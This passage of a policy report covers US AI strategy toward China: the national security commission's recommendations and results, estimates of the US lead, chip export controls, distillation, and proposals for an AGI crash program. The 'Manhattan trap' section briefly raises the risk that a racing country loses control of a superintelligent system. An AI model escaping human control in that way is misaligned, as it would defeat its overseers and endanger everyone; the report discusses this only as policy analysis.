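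The difference is mainly in the means, since the commission relied on grants, contracts, tax credits and prizes, all of which a company can turn down. Schmidt made the same distinction to the Senate a week before the report came out, writing in *Emerging Technologies and Defense* (Schmidt, 2021) that American technology companies "are not instruments of state power." Yet he also wanted a "hybrid approach" that would align government and private efforts more closely.

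That freedom to refuse would shrink if the government became so important a customer that few companies could afford to say no.

The commissioners also opposed a complete break with China. They thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology, and proposed cutting ties only in selected sectors. They wanted regular high-level talks with Beijing on emerging technologies, to raise American concerns and to cooperate on problems such as climate change.

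### Advising the government to buy

In his Senate testimony, Schmidt told the Pentagon that much of the new technology it needed was already on the commercial market. "Buy more of it," he wrote. The commission also urged civilian agencies to consider ready-made commercial products first and wanted federal purchasing to "create markets for AI."

This advice exposed the commission to the charge that technology firms were telling the government to buy from them. In a related objection to NAIRR in 2021, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, feared that running the service on those companies' clouds would strengthen them, even though it was supposed to offset their dominance. In 2022, CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission.

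In December 2022, the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle shared access to cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. Executives from all four companies had sat on the commission. But the Pentagon had been trying to buy a large commercial cloud since before the commission existed, so the award is poor evidence that the commission's advice led to it.

The commissioners gave a partial reply in their own writings, which named consolidation in the AI industry as a threat to American competitiveness. Schmidt told senators he worried that only "a few big companies and powerful states" could afford the biggest breakthroughs. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to quadruple its contracts with early-stage technology firms. They also asked private companies to put $1 billion over five years into a nonprofit that would support AI research and training.

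The charge is weak against the research budget, much of which would have gone to universities and laboratories, but stronger against the proposals on purchasing and cloud computing. Buying existing software is often sensible, whoever recommends it. But a commission with four cloud executives was poorly placed to decide whether the government should rent computing power or build its own.

### Testing and safeguards

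The commissioners saw testing as a condition for using AI at all. They reasoned that commanders would not adopt systems that often failed or behaved unpredictably, and that Congress would not pay for them. They recommended more research into making AI secure and reliable, stronger testing at the Pentagon, and senior officials across the government responsible for the proper use of AI. They also wanted a task force on privacy and civil liberties, and a way for people affected by the government's use of AI to seek redress.

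The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that such weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human authorized their use and engineers had designed and tested them properly, and they trusted the Pentagon's existing reviews to ensure this. They also asked the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that principle for their own countries in November 2024.

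Like the four former defense secretaries, the commissioners wanted to win the AI race and still asked for more safeguards. But their main argument for testing was that it would help the military adopt AI. This argument strongly supports tests that lead commanders to trust a system, but offers much less support for a rule that would keep a useful system out of service. The commissioners' confidence in autonomous weapons also depended on the Pentagon keeping the review procedures it had in 2021.

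### Results by 2026

Congress effectively dropped the commission's largest request. In fiscal 2025, the government put about $3.3 billion into civilian AI research, against the commission's target of $16 billion, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Even the White House's own tally of $4.2 billion is about a quarter of the target. For fiscal 2026, the commission wanted $32 billion, and the White House requested $2.8 billion.

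American companies still build the strongest public models, because private investors paid for them. The commissioners' warning about China covers the decade to 2031, so it may yet come true, but the country has so far kept its lead despite the lack of federal research money. CSIS makes a narrower case for public funding, close to that of the four former secretaries, who wanted public money to go where companies have little reason to invest. Its examples include work on privacy and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.

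The commission got part of what it wanted at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research in computing. NSF set up a technology directorate, but Congress didn't create the separate technology foundation that the commission had proposed. In 2022 Congress authorized $20 billion for the directorate over five years, while the commission had wanted $20 billion a year for the foundation. NSF came closer to the plan on AI research institutes. It had funded seven by 2020 and 25 by May 2023, at about $20 million each, so it added 18 of the 30 that the commission requested.

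The commission's clearest success was in chip policy. The CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, provided $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $39 billion to subsidize factories. It also created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing. Schmidt had asked for 40 percent, and Congress raised the credit to 35 percent in 2025.

The commission deserves only some of the credit for the act. Congress had approved the outline of the subsidies in January 2021, two months before the final report, but had not funded them. A chip shortage then stopped work at car factories, which gave legislators a reason to act that had little to do with AI.

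The act's research provisions fared worse. They authorized large funding increases for science agencies, but Congress has to provide the money in separate laws. According to the Atlantic Council, Congress then gave NSF, the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology well below the authorized amounts. Legislators probably found it easier to defend spending on factories in their own states than on research that might produce results in ten years.

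The government later used the chip subsidies to involve itself more deeply in industry than the commission had proposed. In August 2025, the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion in grants to Intel, mostly from the CHIPS and Science Act, into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. The government took no seat on Intel's board, so it doesn't run the company. But owning part of a chip maker is harder to reconcile with the commission's rejection of a state-directed economy than giving it a grant or tax credit.

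NAIRR became a working but modest program. Congress ordered a plan for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the NAIRR Task Force (2023) published a roadmap that would have cost about $2.6 billion over six years. NSF started a pilot in January 2024 with private partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was set to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026).

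NSF has since begun to make the program permanent. In September 2026, it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run an operations center, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The award pays for coordination, training and a website where researchers can find resources. Federal, academic and private providers supply the computing power. The pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years, and NSF reports more than 25 private partners.

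This help is valuable to a university group that could not otherwise run a large experiment. It does less to correct the imbalance that worried the commission, because the program depends partly on contributions from the companies that already have the most compute. While NSF was expanding access to computers, it also canceled many research grants from April 2025 onward, including some on AI and deepfake detection, according to Government Executive.

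### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The commission's mandate ended in October 2021. That month, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit, with Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director. Bajraktari wrote in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* that Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, had urged them to start it. They modeled it on a project that Kissinger led for Nelson Rockefeller in the 1950s, which influenced both parties' platforms in 1960. As a private group, SCSP can advise the government without holding the open meetings that the court had required of the commission.

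SCSP covers more technologies than the commission did, and aims to help the United States win a "techno-economic competition" with China by 2030. In July 2025, SCSP (2025) welcomed Trump's AI Action Plan, even though his administration requested less money for research. It thought the plan broadly matched its long-held views, including the need to unleash private innovation through investment in chips and data centers. The commissioners had put more emphasis on the dangers of relying too heavily on the private sector.

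By 2026, SCSP was running new commissions on robotics and quantum technology. Its robotics commission argued in October that leadership in AI must produce the ability to build and use robots at scale. Another 2026 report discussed how America could win the "AI diffusion race," the contest to spread AI through the economy and around the world. SCSP also published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, about training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

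Channing Lee, of SCSP's staff, joined the argument over whether to slow AI development in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026). Lee wrote that Americans weigh speed against safety, while Chinese officials mostly weigh speed against the Communist Party's control over information and society. Lee found a small community in China working on the risks of frontier models, but little sign that the Chinese military wanted restraint.

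## The size of the American lead and the chip controls meant to keep it

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence feared that China might overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Halfway through that decade, most estimates put American frontier models four to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. The U.S. government has tried to keep this lead mainly through export controls on chips, which it has tightened and loosened several times since 2022.

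### How researchers estimate the lead

Researchers usually measure the American lead by testing a Chinese model, finding the first American model that did equally well, and counting the months between the two releases. For example, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that it was about as good at attacking three simulated computer networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June. On that test, Moonshot was about four months behind.

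The research group Epoch AI measures the American lead with an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. It found that American companies had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about eight months behind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

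By contrast, Stanford HAI concluded in its AI Index that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely." One of its measures is Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Elbaum noted in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026) that the American lead on Arena fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent.

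Former officials' estimates are close to Epoch AI's. In June 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI "czar," put the American lead at six to nine months while arguing against heavy regulation, according to Moriarty's *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). That October, President Biden's former national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, estimated "six months or so," according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). At the same event, Ylli Bajraktari, head of the Special Competitive Studies Project, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck."

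| Source | Comparison | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models on a combined index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Stanford HAI | Top models' scores on Arena | March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| Moriarty | Sacks's estimate | June 2026 | 6–9 months |
| The Harvard Crimson | Sullivan's estimate | October 2026 | About 6 months |

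### Why the figures differ

Arena measures which answers people like, and most people ask questions that several models can answer well. A model that is much better at long programming tasks may score only slightly higher there. This helps explain why Stanford found that American and Chinese models had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025," as quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), while Epoch AI found no Chinese model at the frontier. Stanford HAI also warns that models are improving faster than the tests, and that people increasingly doubt the benchmarks' reliability.

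Measuring the gap in months can mislead too, because the amount of progress in a month depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-point gap would usually equal six months. But it also reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by an average of eight points and only four months. At the usual pace, closing eight points would take nearly seven months. The leading companies were probably improving faster than usual, so a four-month gap represented more progress than before. This comparison is between open and closed models, but the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese.

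The same thing happened with cyberattacks. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, partly on whether it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). AISI estimated that same month that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind on such tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap in scores was large because American models had made some of their largest jumps that spring, and a rival a few months behind had not yet made them.

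The choice of tests and rival models matters as well. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Someone who wants to show that China has caught up can pick the first comparison. In *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), analysts said the model could narrow the gap to "weeks," but the British estimate that month and Sullivan's in October were both higher.

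The American lead is much larger in computing power than on any of these tests. Sullivan said that China produces only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. He added that smuggling and remote access to data centers abroad bring China's effective share closer to 40 percent. If he is right, about nine-tenths of the computing power available to China comes from chips it did not make. Sullivan gave these figures at a public forum without a published method, so they are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

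Evidence on military adoption is even scarcer, because armed forces keep much of what they use secret. Elbaum thinks the Pentagon's advantage rests on American frontier models, but calls access to them only a necessary condition, since the military must also integrate, test and deploy them. None of the figures in the table measures how well either country's armed forces do that.

Some of the people who produce the estimates have a stake in the result. NIST says CAISI's job includes helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI," and CAISI's parent department also runs the chip controls. But its figure is close to Epoch AI's, so it shows no obvious sign of bias. Sullivan credited the lead largely to American access to advanced chips, which reflects well on controls he helped design. Both he and Sacks could use a lead of about six months to support their policies, because a lead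 that size is worth protecting but could still be lost.

### Tightening the controls, 2022–2025

Sullivan explained the aim of the controls at a Special Competitive Studies Project summit in September 2022. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. This is a strong form of race framing because no lead would be large enough to justify relaxing.

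Three weeks later, on October 7, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule controlling advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. Companies needed a license to sell the covered products to China, and officials would normally refuse one. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes that rule and tightens it.

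BIS defined the covered chips by their performance, which gave companies a limit to design around. Nvidia reduced the speed at which its H100 chips exchange data and sold the modified version in China as the H800. The 2023 rule covered the H800 and extended the licensing requirement to more countries. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits.

In December 2024 BIS targeted China's own chip industry. It added 140 entities to its trade blacklist and wrote rules to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*. The rules also covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips need to keep their processors supplied with data.

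The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled the export of some trained models. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes the rule's aim as regulating the global spread of AI models and large groups of chips. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

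### Loosening and tightening again, 2025–2026

Trump's first major change to chip sales was to ban sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy*. The administration allowed the sales again in July. *Market Opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs* reports that the White House said it did so partly because China had eased limits on rare-earth magnets, which American defense and car companies need. The reversal shows officials weighing the race against other interests, since a government that wanted the largest possible lead would not ordinarily trade chips for magnets.

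The administration tightened other controls at the same time. In August 2025 it ended a program that let some foreign companies send American chipmaking equipment to their factories in China without a license, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). BIS said it would let those factories keep running but would not grant licenses to expand them or upgrade their technology.

The largest loosening of the export controls came on December 8, 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. A rule in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, and new American tariffs covered chips at the same performance level, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Sellers had to show that exports would not reduce supply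 for American customers and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips. They could ship no more than half as many chips to China and Macau as to customers in the United States, according to the Federal Register (2026).

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from this generation in one quarter of 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and had included no more such sales in its next forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

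On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China also need licenses for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centers owned by other companies in countries such as Malaysia.

A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

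- Sellers need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a set threshold. By the chip's published performance, the threshold equals about 760 H200s.
- Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among connected data centers, because BIS adds their capacity together.
- Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.
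- Advanced chips also need a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States and meets other conditions.

The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The January policy still governs direct sales to China. Under it, a Chinese company may buy H200s if BIS approves the sale, but more powerful chips remain subject to a presumption of denial.

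The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule for BIS to issue. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The unusual arrangement may reflect disagreement inside the administration over how strictly to treat China. *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) reports that analysts expect the incoming Democratic-led Congress to tighten chip controls while Trump tries to steady relations with Beijing.

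### Deny the chips or sell them

The argument for denying China chips is that frontier models need a lot of compute and China cannot make enough advanced chips itself. With fewer American chips, it should have fewer and smaller training runs and be able to run fewer copies of a finished model. If winning means reaching a new capability first, even a short delay could be decisive. The argument holds even if China keeps making progress, as long as it does so more slowly than the United States.

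Supporters of sales also say they want America to win, and they worry about whose technology the world will build on. They argue that Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips will write their software for chips from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Huawei would then earn the money to improve its products and might later sell them to other countries. BIS made a version of this argument when it loosened the rules. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem," according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

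Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put it more strongly in May 2025, when he called the controls a "failure" that gave Chinese companies "the spirit" to develop their own chips, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). He has an obvious interest, since his company makes the chips. Trump has a smaller interest through his Nvidia shares, which a Reuters review valued at $11 million to $55 million, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and that he cannot direct them.

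Replying to Huang in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger thezvi makes the good point that as long as buyers everywhere want more AI chips than factories can make, each chip that goes to China is one that American customers have to do without. Nvidia would lose little by staying out of China, because it could sell the same output elsewhere. The January 2026 rule is meant to address this objection by requiring sellers to show that Americans will not go short. Sellers can meet that condition more easily with an older product than with Nvidia's newest chips, which compete more directly for factory capacity.

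### What DeepSeek, smuggling and Huawei show

In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model briefly matched the best American system in Stanford's comparison. The company reported that it had trained the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 H800 chips, far fewer than American companies were assembling for their frontier models. DeepSeek became critics' main evidence that clever engineering had made the chip controls pointless.

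That conclusion goes too far. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek's success is better evidence of the weakness of the first rules than of the effect of a full ban. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips. American companies can also copy DeepSeek's more efficient training method and run it on more chips. As of April 2026, CAISI still found DeepSeek's newest model months behind. The case is good evidence that the controls could not keep China far behind, and fairly good evidence that they made catching up harder.

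Smuggling is a more serious problem for the policy of denial. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis says its data shows that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That is about a million chips if each draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. This is one firm's estimate, but it fits Sullivan's claim that most of China's effective computing power comes from chips made outside its own factories.

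Huang had earlier said there was no evidence of such diversion, and joked that Nvidia's large servers could not "fit in pockets," according to Zuhair in *NVIDIA’s CEO Claims There’s No Evidence of AI Chips Going Into China*. American investigators began looking into Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in 2024. The Commerce Department put it on the trade blacklist in November 2026, citing the risk that American technology could reach China, according to *On the day Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia as CEO* (2026). Megaspeed obtained billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and reportedly passed them to unknown locations, "probably including China," as Tatlow wrote in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (2026), though the blacklisting does not prove where they went.

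Because of large-scale smuggling, the United States has never tested complete denial. Chinese companies still want American chips enough to pay smugglers for them, which they would be unlikely to do if Huawei's products were as good. So the controls probably hold these companies back, though less than their designers intended. Better enforcement could matter more than a further cut in the chip performance that BIS allows.

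Evidence on Chinese chip output is mixed. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei could make millions of AI chips in one year but would run short of high-bandwidth memory the next. This is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's 4 percent if both are counting chips, because Nvidia would have to make at least 50 million a year. Sullivan may have meant computing power, or Huawei may have fallen well short of the forecast. Huang may be right that the controls encouraged Chinese companies to make their own chips, but the 2024 restrictions on memory and equipment also limit how many they can make.

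China's behavior weakens the argument for keeping it dependent on American chips. About two weeks after the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. But members of Congress were then proposing a bill, the Chip Security Act, to make exported chips report their location, so the fear had some basis. Lawmakers of both parties pressed for the bill again in November 2026. It could help stop smuggling, but it would also give Beijing another reason to avoid American chips.

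Sales might still slow the move to domestic chips. A Chinese company with a deadline will often buy the better chip, whatever its government would prefer, and $2.4 billion in sales in one quarter is evidence of demand. But supporters of sales need to show that these purchases make Chinese companies postpone the move, and sales figures alone aren't enough to establish that. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), from Chinese state media, quotes experts who think American pressure could speed up the shift. That supports Huang's prediction, but Beijing has an interest in persuading Washington that the controls are useless.

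The present evidence favors denying chips to China over the next year or two, while compute is scarce and China makes too few of its own. The case for selling them depends on longer-term effects that are harder to check. Those effects matter more if RAND is right that the race is a marathon rather than a sprint to AGI.

### Distillation and theft from AI laboratories

Chinese companies can also learn directly from American models through distillation. A developer sends a strong model (the "teacher") many questions, collects its answers, and trains another model (the "student") to answer in the same way. The developer needs only the teacher's answers, so distillation works even when the company that built the teacher keeps its inner workings secret.

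Elbaum calls distillation a major driver of the narrowing gap. To show how cheap it is, he cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. The comparison exaggerates the saving because the Stanford researchers started with Llama and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model, so their $600 was in addition to Meta's $82,000. They showed that distillation can cheaply improve an existing model, but not that a frontier model can be built for $600.

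On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). AI companies everywhere do use it, often on their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing products, and the officials' defense does not address the charge that Chinese companies broke those terms on a huge scale.

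According to Reuters, an American official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters named none of the three, and outsiders have little way to check their claims because only the companies know what they trained on.

The public evidence fits the more modest view better. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to scaling01, and training a model of that size takes a great deal of compute and engineering skill, wherever the data comes from. It is also unclear how much the gap has narrowed. It has nearly vanished on Arena and shrunk somewhat in cyberattacks, but CAISI's estimate of eight months in April 2026 was slightly longer than Epoch AI's average since 2023. Distillation may do more to explain how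 Chinese companies have kept up with fewer chips. It is less useful for overtaking American companies, because it requires a stronger model to copy.

If distillation matters as much as Elbaum thinks, chip controls alone cannot protect the lead. He proposes that the Pentagon place liaisons inside frontier AI companies and arrange for the military to have exclusive use of important new models before their public release. This would be a close form of pooling. It would also reverse the usual advice, since companies would delay releasing models in order to win the race.

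Theft could harm the United States more than distillation does, because someone who copied a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, would have the whole model. Thieves can also take designs and methods. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with two Chinese companies. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Better security at the laboratories would protect the lead without the trade-offs of chip sales, and it would be worth having even without a race.

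## From a proposed Manhattan Project for AI to the Genesis Mission

Export controls and better security protect the American lead by holding China back. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, proposed extending the lead by developing AGI before China could. It called for a program like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. A year later, President Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI.

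### What the commission asked for

The commission made 32 recommendations in its annual report and ranked the AGI program first, according to MeriTalk. It asked Congress to give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, so that suppliers would have to fill its orders before other customers'.

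The commission proposed that private companies, rather than a government laboratory, do the work with public money. By contrast, the Army ran the original Manhattan Project, and the government owned the plants and the bombs. The commission's recommendation included no budget and no rule for deciding who would own the finished system.

It was also unclear what would count as completing the program. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every kind of thinking, but added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, and a system could meet the first standard without meeting the second.

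The commission offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI," but the commission's report of almost 800 pages mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States race to build it. *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, published by The Decoder, quotes the commissioners as describing the two countries as "neck and neck." They were referring to critical technologies in general, with each country ahead in some. That is a reason to worry about competition, but it isn't evidence of a Chinese crash program. The commissioners also referred to "ChatGPT-3," which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. These mistakes don't affect the main argument, but they suggest that few technical experts checked the text.

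The commissioners could reply that a secret Chinese program might go undetected until it succeeded, so waiting for proof would be reckless. The Manhattan Project itself began after scientists who feared a German bomb urged the American government to build one. That precaution was reasonable given what people knew in 1939, but the project continued even after Allied investigators had found, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb.

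### Sabotage and the "Manhattan trap"

The proposal suited the political mood. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners that February, described a bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI companies. The best-known objection came in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who also wanted to compete with China. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier to AI companies and the Pentagon.

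Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang objected to one country trying to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. The first state to have it might be able to disarm its rivals, or might lose control of the AI. Either outcome could destroy the rivals, so they would try to stop the project. They could spy on it, secretly corrupt its training runs, and finally attack its power plants or data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. They also thought that the United States could not hide such a project as it had hidden the atomic bomb, because satellites can find very large data centers by their size and heat.

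There are good reasons to doubt that China would go so far. Bombing an American data center would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Cyberattacks are less risky, but engineers save copies of a model throughout training and can often restart from the last good one. Chinese leaders would also have to guess when to strike, since nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence. If they feared the technology enough to sabotage a government project, they would have reason to sabotage OpenAI or Anthropic too, so the threat of sabotage is partly an argument against building superintelligence at all, whoever pays for it. Still, a program that Congress had explicitly told to race would be more provocative, because they would have little doubt about who meant to use the result.

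Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a broader objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). The case for racing, they argued, assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous:

- A country that expects to lose has a reason to attack before its rival finishes.
- Leaders in a hurry will accept a higher risk of losing control of the system.
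- The few people who control a successful system could gain power over their own country that no court or legislature could check.

Giving up the assumptions avoids these dangers but also removes much of the reason for a crash program. Katzke and Futerman concluded that both governments would do better to hold back if each could trust the other to do the same.

Supporters of racing can object to this condition on the grounds that China could continue if the United States stopped alone. An agreement between the two would also be hard to verify, because satellite images can reveal a data center but not what its operators are training. This objection is serious, but it is strongest if China is already racing, which the commission claimed without giving evidence.

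Supporters can also argue that one government project would be safer than several companies racing each other. It might be better protected against spies and have no need to release a product before quarterly results. But its safety would depend on its instructions, and the commission's stated goal was "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

### Trump's order of November 2025

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, describes a "race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." The Energy Department runs the mission, and several of its national laboratories began as Manhattan Project sites.

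The order does not mention AGI. It directs the energy secretary to build a shared platform that combines supercomputers, AI models and the scientific data that federal agencies have collected over decades. A model trained on laboratory records might, for example, suggest a new battery material. A robotic laboratory could then make and test it, and the model could use the results to improve its next suggestion.

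Trump's order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 270 days to try to demonstrate a first version of the platform, and a year to report on results, including measurable scientific advances. The president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. The order provided no money, so the work depends on what Congress appropriates.

The government contributes its laboratories, its data, and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum 'Genesis Mission' Research Platform* (2025) lists Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, AMD, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI among the companies taking part. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said government was "not going to design the new biggest machines" or build them, according to GovCIO Media. AMD is a partner on Lux and Discovery, two supercomputers at Oak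 Ridge National Laboratory. Oracle's cloud business and Nvidia are partners on two other supercomputers, Equinox and Solstice. Department of Energy (2026) slides show operating schedules for these machines. Universities lead many of the research projects.

Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, found it unclear what the companies would gain from joining the research proposals. They may hope to find new customers, and scientists who learn on a company's products may keep using them. Federal data could be worth more, because a company free to train its commercial models on decades of taxpayer-funded experiments would have something its competitors could not buy. Trump left the energy secretary to set policies on data use, licensing and ownership, including ownership of inventions from AI-directed experiments.

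### Money and progress by late 2026

In December 2025 the Energy Department announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at its own laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026) describes a funding competition that followed in March and the resources that partners had provided by November. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) covers the larger awards that October. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, gave a House committee the figure for the whole government in July, according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

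| What the figure counts | Date | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First awards for AI in science | December 2025 | $320 million | Zhang |
| Funding competition covering 21 challenges | March 2026 | $293 million | Department of Energy |
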